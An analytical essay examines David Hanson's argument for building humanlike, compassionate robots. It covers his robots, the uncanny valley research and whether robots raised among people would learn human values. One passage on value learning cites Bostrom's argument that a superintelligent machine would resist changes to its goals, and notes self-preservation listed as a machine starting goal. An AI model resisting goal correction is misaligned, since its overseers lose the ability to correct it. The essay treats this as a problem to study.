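# David Hanson's case for humanlike, compassionate robots

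## Who David Hanson is and what he wants to build

David Hanson, born in Dallas in 1969, is an American sculptor and roboticist who builds robots with expressive, humanlike faces. He founded Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that makes Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. Hanson expects machines with artificial intelligence (AI) to become more intelligent than people, and he thinks they may be dangerous unless they come to understand us and care about us. He proposes giving them human faces and bringing them up in human company. Many other makers of sociable robots have kept their machines' faces abstract or cartoonish, partly because of the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that a figure just short of fully human repels people. Hanson rejects this approach and has spent much of his career trying to show that it is wrong.

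### From sculpture to robotics

Hanson came to robots through art. According to *The Man Who Mistook His Girlfriend For A Robot*, a profile in *Popular Science* (Ferber, 2003), he spent two years as a physics student in Texas, dropped out, and in 1992 won a place at the Rhode Island School of Design. He earned a degree there in film, animation and video, and took a class in artificial intelligence at nearby Brown University. In 1995 he built a head in his own likeness on a retractable five-foot stalk. It wheeled from room to room while a remote operator chatted with people through it. Hanson told Ferber he had long had the idea of "turning a sculpture into a smart sentient being."

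After graduating, he worked as an artist, eventually at Disney in Los Angeles, where he sculpted theme-park characters and researched new materials. In 2000 he heard a talk by Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who was developing electroactive polymers, plastics that change shape under a voltage, as artificial muscles for robots. Hanson showed him a portfolio, and Bar-Cohen asked him to write a book chapter on how a network of such muscles could move a robot. By early 2002 Hanson was a graduate student in interactive arts and engineering at the University of Texas at Dallas. Bar-Cohen, who needed something striking for a presentation to NASA managers, sent him a plastic skull and gave him a week to turn it into a robot head. Hanson's first head for Bar-Cohen, Andy-roid, had four motors and a handful of expressions, which Ferber found unconvincing. Hanson completed his doctorate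 in 2007.

Accounts of when he founded Hanson Robotics range from 2003 to 2013. The company existed well before 2013, since Design News (2007) called him president of Hanson Robotics Inc. in January 2007, before he had finished his doctorate. Johnston (2011), in *A robot with a wink and a smile*, still placed the firm just outside Dallas. It moved to Hong Kong in 2013, and some writers seem to date its founding from around then. Segarra (2019), for example, described the company as four years old in *Hanson Robotics Names Jeanne Lim As CEO*. A 2003 founding is harder to confirm, as Ferber's profile from September of that year describes him as a student buying robot parts with his loans.

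### K-Bot and the mechanics of an expression

Hanson first drew wide attention in February 2003, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Denver. He showed a room of reporters a backless robot head bolted to a wooden platform and plugged it into his laptop. The robot, K-Bot, was modeled on his lab assistant, Kristen Nelson. It had soft, flesh-toned skin, digital cameras in its eyes and 24 servomotors, small motors that turn to a set angle and hold it. When Hanson tapped the keys, the head looked left and right, smiled, frowned, sneered and knit its brows. It did not yet have the software to mimic the people in front of it. The parts, including brass plumbing for the neck, came from hobby, craft and hardware stores and cost about $400.

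The design copies the way a living face works. Muscles under the skin shorten and pull the skin with them, each in its own direction. The occipitofrontalis, for example, lifts the eyebrow and wrinkles the forehead, while the depressor anguli oris pulls down the corner of the mouth. The psychologist Paul Ekman had already catalogued which combinations of muscles produce which expressions, so Hanson could use anatomy as a construction plan. In K-Bot, nylon fishing line replaced muscle. Each line ran from a motor inside the head to an anchor in the skin. When the motor turned, it pulled the line and moved that patch of face roughly as the muscle would have. The controller forms an expression by moving a set of motors to particular positions together. To show surprise, for instance, it raises the eyebrows and opens the mouth. Ferber reports that getting this to look right took a lot of adjustment,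 because small changes in where a line pulls alter the expression.

The skin was the harder problem. Hanson's early heads had urethane skins, which were too stiff and heavy for small motors to move. He and Nelson mixed 970 combinations of ingredients before settling on a stable, stretchy polymer that Hanson named Frubber (at first F'rubber, from "foam" and "rubber"). By 2007 Frubber was a silicone foam, up to 70 percent air by volume. A foam with 30 percent of the material of solid rubber ought to take about 30 percent of the energy to deform, but Hanson told Design News that a typical mix needs only a tenth of the force to stretch and a thirteenth to compress. He attributed the extra reduction to the shape of the air cells, which unfold like an accordion.

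Low force allows small motors, which need little power. Hanson's later portrait of Albert Einstein had 33 motors, about half of which could pull both ways, imitating muscles that work in opposing pairs. The head ran on ten watts from eight AA batteries. By Hanson's account, other expressive robots and theme-park figures typically drew more than three kilowatts and had to stay tethered to a power supply. These numbers are Hanson's own, but Bar-Cohen, who had one of the heads in his laboratory, also singled out how little force and power the heads required. Low power use matters to Hanson's goal of bringing robots into daily life, because a robot that must stay plugged in will encounter few people.

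Timing is the other constraint. Hanson said that an expression prompted by eye contact may have to appear in under a third of a second to seem real, and that the control system has to update every 20 to 30 milliseconds to maintain eye contact.

In 2003 Hanson offered K-Bot as "a face for social robotics", partly for reasons unrelated to superintelligent machines. He argued that a realistic head would push AI researchers to combine vision, language and movement in one system. Craig Smith, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, thought it could help in studying emotion, because an experimenter could control each facial movement separately, which even trained actors find difficult. But when someone at the Denver meeting asked about his ultimate goal, Hanson described a compassionate robot that would be "a peer, a friend."

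### What "genius machines" means

Hanson later called that goal "genius machines". In an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization, he defined them as machines with "greater than human-level intelligence, creativity, wisdom, and compassion" (Jewell, 2018). He hopes they will take on problems such as poverty, clean energy and bad schooling in ways that people alone cannot. The name was in use by July 2013, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published an interview with him titled *Genius Machines* (2013).

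Hanson's aim has hardly changed. In his 2009 TED talk, *Robots that "show emotion"* (transcript at Digitalcast), he contrasted the money going into machines that kill with his own character robots, which he hoped could "plant the seed for robots that actually have empathy". In a 2011 essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted at length in the Foresight Institute's *Will building humanlike robots promote friendly AI*, he argued on safety grounds that machines must gain "deep understanding and compassion towards people" before they "awaken", meaning before they acquire free, creative, general intelligence. After that, he wrote, it will be too late to ask them to adopt our values. In a 2017 opinion piece for the South China Morning Post, *Why the world needs benevolent robots that can learn to love*, he still sought "kind and wise genius machines".

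That phrase combines several qualities that can exist separately. Hanson explained intelligence to Jewell as the capacity to create, solve problems and understand the world, so creativity is largely part of it. He does not assume that intelligence brings kindness. Pressman (2017), in *Robot Developer Warns Artificial Intelligence Developments Could Lead to Catastrophe*, reports that Hanson warned a 2017 conference in Guangzhou that superintelligent machines might or might not be friendly. He said he hoped for "super benevolent" ones.

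He is less explicit about the difference between wisdom and compassion, but his remarks on ethics in Deutsche Telekom's *Humanoid robots for better coexistence* suggest one. He said there that human ethics comes from understanding consequences, with the help of imagination, and from "the motivation to do right by people". It seems fair to call the first wisdom and the second compassion. Hanson wants machines to have both. On that reading, a machine with only wisdom could foresee that an action would hurt someone and be indifferent to it, and one with only compassion could do damage despite meaning well.

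Hanson's stated aim is for robots to feel compassion, not only to behave compassionately. In the 2017 essay he predicted technology that is "literally alive, self-sufficient, feeling, aware", and wrote that robots must learn to love and learn what it is to be loved. UN News' *Robots can and will "walk among us,"* (2017) also reported his view that robots "which feel real emotions" could benefit humanity. He does not claim to have built such a robot. He conceded in the 2011 essay that robots had neither love nor compassion yet, and in Omdena's *Creator of Sophia robot on why we need to build compassionate robots* he said Sophia's memory and emotional variables create "a compelling illusion of life and consciousness."

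The kind of friendship Hanson describes may well require a machine that feels something, while safety seems to require only that the machine reliably act well toward people, whether or not it feels anything. Hanson tends to treat these two motives as a single goal, so evidence that a robot behaves kindly can look like progress toward a robot that cares.

### The robots and the company today

Hanson and his colleagues have built dozens of robots, but four come up most often. The Philip K. Dick android (2005) is modeled on the science fiction writer and answers questions using a conversational program trained on his writings. Zeno (2007) is a small robot boy with a deliberately cartoonish face. Sophia (2016) is the company's most famous robot, and Hanson calls it his masterpiece. It was partly modeled on Audrey Hepburn, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Grace is a later robot for healthcare.

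In 2018 Hanson told Jewell that the company had around 50 staff and made its money by renting, leasing and maintaining robots. Jeanne Lim became chief executive in January 2019, but Hanson was chief executive again by February 2025, when he appeared on stage with Sophia for Synapse's *If only humans could reboot themselves* (2025). The same year he took Sophia to a meeting of YPO, a network of company leaders, on whether robots could relieve loneliness. YPO's *The Future of Robotics* (2025) summarized his aim as machines that are friends and "more than just tools".

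On April 29, 2026, Sophia sang three original songs with a student orchestra in Hong Kong (Hong Kong Baptist University, *HKBU Symphony Orchestra utilises AI and art tech*, 2026). Mishra (2026), in *Robot sings with live orchestra in AI-themed concert in Hong Kong*, reported Sophia saying that it does not feel emotions as people do but wants to "simulate that connection" as faithfully as it can. Hanson Robotics states that its writers script some of what Sophia says, so the remark is not testimony about an inner life. It is, however, much more modest than what Hanson hopes for. The directory Find AI List's *Hanson Robotics* credits the company with moving from research prototypes to production-ready machines such as Grace, but the stage appearances are much better documented than that change.

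### The argument in four steps

Hanson's 2017 essay has the most compact version of his case for the human face. It starts from the claim that people have an innate preference for faces and a readiness to empathize with other humans. From there the argument goes as follows:

1. **Acceptance of the face.** People will accept a robot sooner, and trust it more, if it has a pleasing face and a full range of human expressions.
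2. **Rich interaction.** Because they accept it, people will deal with the robot much as they deal with one another, in conversation, through eye contact and expression, and over time.
3. **Learned values.** From this contact the robot will learn what people are like and what matters to them. Hanson's model is the baby, which learns from handling the world and from other people's faces. He holds that data from the web cannot do the same job.
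4. **Caring action.** Robots raised in this way will act on what they have learned. They will grow up, in his words, "socially well adjusted and live well with humans."

The first two steps are claims about people, and experiments with existing robots can test them. The other two are claims about machines. Hanson's essay moves most quickly from the third to the fourth, although a machine could learn what people value without coming to value it too. Elsewhere Hanson asks for more than upbringing. He told Jewell that designers must also "wire the system" to represent values such as the long-term survival of humans and other life. In GovTech's *Soulful Robots*, he said that machines with a natural interface will converge on our values "to some extent" and that we can then "groom" those values. If engineers have to build in some of the caring, it is less clear how much of it would come from giving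 the robot a humanlike face.

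## Can a very humanlike face be appealing? Hanson against the uncanny valley

The uncanny valley hypothesis challenges the first step of Hanson's argument, that people will accept a humanlike face. Masahiro Mori, then a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the idea in 1970 in *Energy*, a magazine from a Japanese subsidiary of Standard Oil. Hardly anyone responded, but by 2003 Ferber could describe Hanson as breaking a "decades-old taboo" among robot designers.

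### Mori's curve and his advice

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012, authorized English translation) compares the pursuit of humanlike robots to climbing a mountain, where a hiker can get closer to the summit and still lose height because there are valleys on the way. Mori's graph plots affinity, roughly the warmth a person feels toward the thing, against human likeness. An industrial robot arm has little of either and sits near the origin. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first hill. Past the top of that hill, affinity drops sharply below zero, and it recovers only close to full human likeness, where Mori places a healthy person on a second peak.

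Mori's example for the bottom of the valley is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. It looks real, but becomes eerie when someone shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip. Mori suspected that this reaction is part of an instinct for self-preservation that warns us of nearby dangers such as corpses, though he admitted he had not yet considered the question deeply.

Movement, in Mori's account, makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper. A robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face and could smile. Its designer found that the speed of the smile was crucial, because at half speed the expression turned creepy. This matters for Hanson because he wants his robots to move, talk and hold eye contact.

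Mori advised designers to stop at the first peak, because trying for the second risks falling into the valley. He recommended deliberately nonhuman designs, pointing out that eyeglasses can be charming even though they look nothing like eyeballs. Four decades later, Kageki (2012) asked him in *An Uncanny Mind* whether designers should now aim beyond the valley. Mori had not changed his mind, and he compared the attempt to carving a Buddha, where one last touch of the knife may ruin the statue.

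### Hanson's objections

Hanson heard about the valley in early 2002 from Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at MIT. She had designed her robot Kismet, with its enormous blue eyes, to fall near Mori's first peak. Breazeal told Ferber that a mechanical human face is "disquieting" if it looks slightly wrong, and that a realistic one would be "doubly creepy" if it moved wrongly. Hanson admired her work and said he felt sad and defiant.

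Hanson's first objection was that nobody had tested the uncanny valley hypothesis. He called it "really pseudoscientific, but people treat it like it's science." Sara Kiesler, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, partly agreed. She told Ferber that there was evidence on both sides and called the debate "theological". Mori conceded much of the point too, telling Kageki that the valley was an intuition that grew out of his childhood dislike of wax figures, and that he had meant it more as advice to designers than as a scientific statement. But an untested hypothesis can still be true, so this objection is mainly a reason to run experiments.

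Hanson also argued that realism can't be plotted on a single axis, because it depends on shape, timing, movement and behavior. Two robots could be equally humanlike overall, one with perfect skin and clumsy motion and the other the reverse, and there is no reason to expect people to like them equally. Mori's own examples support Hanson. The prosthetic hand looks fine but feels horrible, and the same smile is pleasant or creepy depending on its speed. Later researchers have reached a similar view. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (2022), Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman write that human likeness has many interacting dimensions. They also distinguish it from realism. Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix had suggested two objective measures of realism in 2013, the resolution of a computer-modeled face's surface texture and the number of polygons in its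 shape. Hanson's objection to Mori's graph has held up well, but people might still recoil from many near-human robots even if no single number describes how human a robot is.

The objection closest to Hanson's own training comes from art. In *Upending the Uncanny Valley* (2005), Hanson, Olney and colleagues argued that figurative art succeeds at every level of abstraction and realism. They redrew Mori's graph with examples that included Michelangelo's *Pietà* and Disney's mechanical Abraham Lincoln. They also cited Ron Mueck, whose sculptures of people are extremely realistic in many respects but far too large or too small. They conceded that Mueck's work can be "unsettling indeed" but said the public seems to respond with awe, though they had no data on that response. A gallery visitor may also enjoy being unsettled for ten minutes by a motionless sculpture, but that is very different from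 accepting it as a companion.

In the same paper, the authors argue that there is "little to lose" by making robots that look uncanny, and much to learn about people. That is a good reason to build such robots for research, but it does not help much with Hanson's larger plan, which requires people to like the robot enough to spend time with it.

### The two surveys of 2005

Hanson and colleagues then tested the uncanny valley with two web surveys. In the first, they showed videos of two Hanson robots, a female head called Eva making facial expressions and a robotic pirate gesturing. Of the respondents, 73% found both robots appealing, 85% said they looked lively and not dead, and 0.0% said that human-looking robots disturbed them. Hanson and colleagues stressed that people gave these answers even though the robots had obvious flaws, such as a head on a stick with no back.

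In the second survey, respondents judged six still images, ranging from cartoonish to realistic, as acceptable or unacceptable. On a scale from −100 to +100, the images scored +81, +81, +81, +70, +75 and +72, in order from most cartoonish to most realistic. Since no score fell below zero, the authors concluded that there does not appear to be an inherent valley.

In *Exploring the Uncanny Valley with Japanese Video Game Characters*, Schneider, Wang and Yang (2007) objected that Hanson had shown an undisclosed number of people two robots he had made himself, and they found the favorable result unsurprising. The sample size matters because, if none of 30 respondents is disturbed, the share of the population who would be disturbed could still plausibly be as high as 10%, whereas with 300 respondents the upper limit is about 1%. Hanson's paper also does not report who the respondents were or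 how they were recruited, and people who answer a web survey about robots may like robots more than most. The first survey also did not include a cartoonish robot or a real person for comparison, so it could not show whether appeal rises or falls with realism.

The second survey does compare levels of realism, but six acceptable images cannot rule out a dip between them. If the images sat at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a scale of human likeness, all six could be acceptable despite a dip between 82 and 98, roughly where Mori's argument would place one. Adding more images would help only somewhat, because countless faces could count as 90% human and some will be prettier than others. One appealing face at that level refutes the claim that every such face repels people, but most of them still might, and a designer deciding whether to attempt a realistic face needs to know whether they do.

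A person can also find a picture both acceptable and eerie, and Mori's hypothesis is about eeriness. The three more realistic images scored about nine points lower on average than the three cartoonish ones, though whether that difference means anything depends, again, on how many people answered. The survey used still images, so it didn't test movement, which Mori expected to increase the eeriness.

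Hanson seems to have known that reactions to his robots vary more than the 0.0% implies. According to Agartha Art Gallery's profile *David Hanson*, he has said that realistic robots may split the market between people who love them and people who find them disturbing. An average can hide this division. For example, a robot that 70% of people like and 30% cannot stand would do well in a survey like Hanson's but still fail as a nurse on a hospital ward.

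### The Path of Engagement

Hanson and colleagues proposed replacing the valley with a "Path of Engagement", in which a figure at any level of realism can engage people socially if it is designed well, but can also disturb them. In this account, realism changes how closely people look. Hanson and colleagues concede that people "get more sensitive with increasing levels of realism". They suggest that a realistic face transmits more information, and that a person deep in conversation is not watching for danger, so a face that behaves strangely or looks unhealthy may set off a fear reflex or merely feel dreamlike.

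This concession brings Hanson much closer to Mori than the paper's title suggests. Hanson and colleagues give no formula, but a simple one makes the point. Let *h* stand for how humanlike a face is, *d* for the size of its flaws, *s(h)* for people's sensitivity to flaws at that level of likeness, and *b(h)* for how appealing a flawless face would be. Then

appeal = *b(h)* − *s(h)* × *d*.

Hanson mainly claims that *b(h)* is high at every level, but he concedes that *s(h)*, people's sensitivity to flaws, rises with *h*. Suppose people are five times as sensitive to flaws in a near-human face as in a cartoon. The same flaw then reduces the realistic robot's appeal by five times as much, and its maker has to shrink the flaw to a fifth of its size to limit the loss to that of the cartoon. Engineers can rarely do that, so the average appeal of the robots they build would fall as the robots became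 more realistic. Real people have almost no flaws of this kind, so appeal would rise again at the far end, leaving a valley in the curve.

Diel and colleagues list seven ways researchers have understood the uncanny valley, one of which is increasing sensitivity to nonhuman features. So Hanson disagrees with Mori mostly about whether the dip is inevitable and whether designers should take it as a warning or a challenge.

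In his 2006 paper "Exploring the aesthetic range for humanoid robots", Hanson argued that people have evolved neural templates for beauty, illness and danger, that uncanny feelings depend on these templates, and that sufficiently attractive features can override those feelings. The design chapter *Realism, the Uncanny Valley and Stylistic Solutions* quotes the paper at length. Hanson asked participants to rate images from 1 to 10 for realism, appeal, eeriness and familiarity. The images ranged from abstract robots through realistic androids to the real people whom the androids portray. The ratings did not follow Mori's curve. The study was better designed than the 2005 survey because it measured eeriness directly and included real humans, but it still used a limited set of still pictures, so it could also have missed a dip. Hanson's dissertation, *Humanizing Interfaces – an Integrative Analysis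 of HumanLike Robots*, followed in 2007 and was published as a book in 2017.

One difficulty with the Path of Engagement is that "good design" can come to mean whatever people happen to like. If a realistic robot repels people, its design can then be blamed, and no result could count against the theory. The same chapter shows how easily this happens. Its author judges that KASPAR, a research robot with a face made from a resuscitation-doll mask, looks "dead, cold, and uncanny", and suggests that painted eyebrows, eyelashes and some make-up might fix this. That is one person's judgment, but a fair test would be to change only the make-up and ask separate groups of people how eerie each version looks.

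### What other researchers found

Early experiments produced some evidence for both sides. *Putting a face on android science by exploring an uncanny valley* (2006), a news release from Indiana University, describes a study by Karl MacDorman, who later helped translate Mori's essay. He and his colleagues showed 56 young Indonesian adults 14 short videos of machines, from a mechanical arm to full-bodied androids in conversation, along with a clip of a real woman. Participants rated each for how humanlike, familiar and eerie it was. An earlier experiment, with images that morphed from robot to human, had pointed to a valley at a particular level of likeness, but the videos did not. MacDorman concluded that human likeness is only one of perhaps many influences on eeriness, and that designers could work on the others to overcome the valley. He said Hanson had found the same with still images.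 MacDorman and the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro suggested that the other influences might include bodily proportions, smoothness of movement and the timing of responses.

Schneider and colleagues criticized Hanson's survey and then ran a larger one. They showed 60 people 75 characters from video games and animation, each on a white background for 30 seconds, and asked them to rate how human and how attractive each one looked on a five-point scale. Overall, the more human characters were rated more attractive. But the relation reversed in the middle of the scale, and attractiveness bottomed out at 2.30 for characters with a human score between 3 and 3.5. Schneider and colleagues took this as support for Mori.

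This evidence supports the uncanny valley less than it seems to. The dip came around the middle of the scale rather than just short of human, and the least attractive character was an ogre from *Warcraft*, which its artists presumably meant to be ugly. The individual scores fit Hanson's view fairly well. Bugs Bunny and Crash Bandicoot got almost the same score for human likeness, 2.42 and 2.41, but Bugs scored 3.86 out of 5 for attractiveness and Crash only 2.24, so design made a large difference even between characters who were equally humanlike.

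*My Robotic Doppelgänger* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009) reported no difference between people's feelings toward androids and toward humans. Ishiguro was a co-author, so this test also involved a maker of realistic androids.

The most direct evidence against Hanson's stronger claim comes from Strait and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*. They showed 72 people photographs of 60 robots and humans for 12 seconds each. Participants rated how eerie each one was, and they could press a button to make a picture go away early, which gave the researchers a measure of behavior as well as opinion. Ten of the pictures showed plainly mechanical robots and ten showed ordinary people. The 40 in between were highly humanlike but not typically human, in four groups of ten:

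- robots with an atypical feature, usually a realistic head on a mechanical body;
- robots that viewers could easily mistake for people;
- people with bionic prostheses;
- people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole visible eye.

Strait and colleagues found "a clear and consistent uncanny valley". They also compared two explanations that Kätsyri and colleagues, among others, had singled out in a 2015 review. One is that people dislike atypical features, meaning those that do not belong with the rest of a figure, and the other is that they dislike not knowing whether they are looking at a person or a machine. Both had an effect, but atypical features had the stronger one.

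This result is evidence against the claim that there is no valley, but the study's method limits what we can learn from it about good design. The researchers chose every figure in the middle group because it had either an odd feature or an ambiguous identity, and half of these figures were real people. The study therefore shows that near-human figures with something wrong or puzzling about them put people off, which Hanson could accept. It included no group of near-human faces with nothing wrong with them. The figures also had neutral expressions, so the study didn't test facial expression, the feature Hanson has worked on hardest.

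Together, the two explanations put Hanson in an awkward position. If a realistic robot is obviously a machine, with an open skull or a metal body, it has atypical features, which are one source of aversion. Strait and colleagues give the example of Albert Hubo, which has Hanson's Einstein head on a mechanical body. If he hides the machinery, people may be unable to tell what the robot is, which is the other source of aversion. Telling people beforehand that they will meet a robot might remove some of the ambiguity, but it would not fix a mismatch between the robot's head and body.

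Diel and colleagues reviewed the wider literature. Of 468 studies, 72 met their criteria, giving 247 measurements of the effect. The average Hedges' *g* was 1.01, meaning the uncanny figures scored about one standard deviation worse than the comparison figures. Psychologists call anything above 0.8 large. The biggest effects, at 1.46, came from experiments that distorted faces on purpose, which mostly confirm that people dislike distorted faces. But experiments with existing robots, characters and people averaged 1.20, so the effect is not just a product of deliberate distortion.

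They also name 16 studies that found a valley-shaped curve, including Burleigh's, and a handful that found something else. In a 2019 study by Kätsyri, de Gelder and Takala, for example, affinity simply rose with human likeness. The results may differ partly because the 72 studies used 39 different measures of how people felt. A robot could do well on one measure, such as "attractive", and badly on another, such as "familiar" or "not eerie".

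### Avoiding the valley by design

This evidence refutes the claim that there is no valley. Across many experiments, people have reacted worse to near-human figures than to ordinary people or plainly mechanical robots, although the dip does not always appear and its position varies. Hanson's 2005 surveys tested too few faces to rule out a valley.

The claim that good design can avoid the valley has better support. Strait and colleagues cite work by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer, who repeatedly found that people dislike some highly humanlike robots and like others, which should not happen if likeness alone caused the aversion. The finding shows that an appealing realistic robot is possible, but not how often a designer can produce one on purpose. Hanson's own surveys don't show that he can do it reliably with a robot that moves and talks in front of people. Diel and colleagues point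 out that people may judge a physical object differently from a picture of it, which could help or hurt his case.

Hanson might reply that people will get used to realistic robots once they live with them. He told Ferber that the resistance may come from an identity crisis, because if engineers can mechanize what makes us human, we will feel like mechanisms ourselves. If so, people who already dislike the idea of robots should recoil most. Strait and colleagues measured negative attitudes toward robots with a standard questionnaire and found no significant relationship with aversion. They took this to suggest that more experience with robots is unlikely to remove the effect. That goes further than their data, since they measured attitudes only once and did not follow anyone who lived with a robot. Reactions to a twelve-second look at a photograph are a poor guide to how people would respond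 to a robot after months in the same room, which is what Hanson's plan depends on.

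## Would a robot with a human face learn human values?

Even if people come to accept a realistic robot and spend months with it, Hanson's plan works only if the robot learns human values from that contact and then acts on them. He made this part of his case mostly in two short essays and a series of interviews.

### Why Hanson wants to raise machines

The safety argument comes from Hanson's 2011 essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Why We Should Build Humanlike Robots*. He warned that once machines "awaken", it will be too late to ask them to adopt our values. In the passage the Foresight Institute quotes, he went further and said that any peace with them would require "humanlike character".

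Hanson gives little reason for thinking it would be too late, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives one. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, and that keeping one's present goals is among them. A machine whose goal is to maximize a factory's output, for example, would expect to produce less if somebody changed that goal, so it would have a reason to resist. People would therefore have to instill good values while they can still correct the machine.

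"Humanlike" in the 2011 essay mostly describes a kind, loving and giving character, while in Hanson's workshop it mostly describes faces. A machine could have either without the other, so he needs a reason to think that a human face leads to a humane character.

In his 2017 essay, Hanson compared learning machines to babies. If we deprive babies socially, he wrote, "they suffer and don't develop correctly", and he concluded that a learning machine also needs a body, senses and human company, not just data from the web. In an interview with Kan (2017), he added that a humanlike appearance also "allows the mind of the robots to converge on human understanding." He therefore claims that a human face both gets the robot into human company and helps to shape its mind.

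Hanson also dislikes the alternatives. He told Deutsche Telekom that he feared "feral" AI, which would never come to care about us, and he objected to keeping machines locked up and under constant supervision. If such a machine became sentient, he said, it would be "an alien slave", which is neither ethical nor a good start to a relationship. But a developer can supervise a machine while bringing it up, as parents do with children, and would want to do both if unsure whether the upbringing had worked.

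Hanson's recent remarks make broadly the same case. Synapse's host reported in 2025 that Hanson thinks superintelligence is inevitable. In YPO's interview series *Face to Face with the Future*, online by August 2025, he discussed the face as a tool for building trust and warned about people misusing advanced AI. He has been fairly candid about how much of this is conjecture, telling TVBEurope that it was "my hypothesis" that pursuing very benevolent AI would maximize the benefit for all life.

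### What a face adds to a conversation

A robot reads people's expressions through its cameras, as a phone on a stand could, so it doesn't need a face of its own to do that. A humanlike face helps the robot learn only if people behave differently because of it, for instance by talking longer, showing more of what they feel or correcting the robot's mistakes.

There is good evidence that people respond differently to a robot in the room than to one on a screen. In *The benefits of interactions with physically present robots over video-displayed agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on a live video feed. They greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases. But when it was physically present, they gave it more personal space and were more likely to carry out an odd request to put books in the trash.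 *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments of this kind and found that robots in the room were more persuasive, and viewed more positively, than robots or animated characters on a screen. People responded in much the same way to robots and animated characters when both appeared on screens, so Li concluded that physical presence made the difference.

That helps Hanson's case for a body more than his case for a face, since a robot without a face can also be in the room. At a 2026 event with Sophia, described in Synapse's *We will surpass you* (2026), the roboticist Sylvia Stalker said that people become emotionally attached even to simple machines.

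Some effects of a robot's expressiveness are unwelcome. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants but stayed motionless with others. Sometimes it gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. The researchers recorded brain activity with a sensor on the forehead, measured the hormone oxytocin, asked people how much they trusted the robot and noted how often they took its advice.

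People trusted Pepper less and were less influenced by it when it made errors, whether or not it was expressive. But when the expressive robot misbehaved, their oxytocin (often called the "love hormone") rose, and those with the highest levels trusted it least and followed its advice least often. People may have treated the expressive robot more like a social partner and so taken its rudeness more personally. If so, expressiveness makes an interaction more social, which Hanson's case requires, but does not reliably make it warmer. Pepper has a rigid plastic face, so the experiment tested body language and gaze, not the moving skin that Hanson builds.

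Hanson could answer that a robot can still learn from a wary partner. A robot that notices it has offended someone has learned something about people. Even without a forehead sensor or hormone test, it could notice that its advice was no longer welcome. That seems right, and it suggests that the robot's ability to interpret reactions matters at least as much as its ability to provoke them.

### Is a robot like a baby?

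Neglect harms babies, which shows that human infants need company, but not that company is enough to turn another kind of learner into something like a person. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried something similar when they brought a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their infant son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken commands but never learned to speak, even though she lived in the same house with the same adults as the boy and had a far more humanlike body and brain than any robot has.

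Babies are born disposed to look at faces. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) found in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* that infants in their first hour of life turned further to follow a moving face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Hanson relies on this kind of disposition to explain why we would accept a robot, but it also helps explain why babies learn so much from faces. A robot's camera records a frown as pixels, like any other image, and the robot has no preference for faces unless someone builds one in.

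The preparation probably involves emotion as well as attention. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggested looking for the foundations of human values in emotional systems that we share with other mammals. If they are right, a child who learns that hitting hurts people connects that fact to an existing capacity for distress and attachment, but a robot could learn the same fact without having that capacity.

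Hanson reasonably replies that the dispositions can be built too. He wrote of giving social data to "bio-inspired intelligent algorithms", not to a blank slate, and told Jewell (2018) that designers must wire in certain values. In an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, listed starting goals for machines built on his OpenCog software, including self-preservation and how pleased people seem to be with the system. He admitted that the list had "a certain arbitrariness". Building in dispositions preserves the analogy but weakens the argument, because much of the hard work moves from the upbringing to the design, and nobody yet knows how to write down what a baby starts with. Hanson conceded to Kan that there was "no magic formula" for general intelligence, though he hoped to have an AI with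 a human child's abilities within three to five years, or by 2022 at the latest.

Even if robots learned values exactly as children do, some could turn out cruel. Most children with loving parents turn out decent, but some don't, and societies survive because one cruel person usually has limited power. A superintelligent machine might not have those limits. Hanson wants robots that are "better than people ethically", and an upbringing that works only as well as a human one would not achieve that. He also told Jewell that computers learn and amplify whatever prejudices we feed them. This applies to what a robot hears from a family as well as to what it learns from a dataset.

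### Is data from the web too little?

Hanson's premise looks wrong as a claim about what a machine can know. In 2017 it was plausible that a machine could not learn what people care about from text. A year later, in an interview excerpted by Hanson Robotics (2018), Hanson was still contrasting "real understanding" with the "shallow representations" of "mere deep learning." Since then, models that learned largely from text, without a childhood or a face, have become able to describe human values in detail. They can explain why a broken promise hurts more when it comes from a friend, or how two religious traditions would judge the same act.

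This is not so surprising in hindsight, because people write constantly about what matters to them. Text also covers things that a household robot would rarely or never witness, such as wars, famines and disputed wills. Hanson's own proposal requires this breadth. Pressman reports him as saying that a benevolent superintelligence must understand the consequences of its actions at "civilization scale", and a machine would learn little about those from household conversations.

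A robot would also get much less language from conversation than developers can get from the web. If it talked with people for eight hours a day, at 100 words a minute, it would take in about 17.5 million words a year. It would need some 57,000 years to reach a trillion words, and developers train large language models on more than that. Ten thousand robots pooling their experience would need just under six years, but a company would have to place a great many robots in homes before face-to-face talk could supply as many words as the web.

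Hanson's best reply is that a machine can learn more from some words than from others. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of what a language model reads, which suggests that interaction can teach more per word, although evolution may explain part of the difference. Tone, hesitation and expression also carry information that a transcript loses. A machine would also have to spend time with a particular widow to learn what she misses, because the web covers only what widows in general tend to miss.

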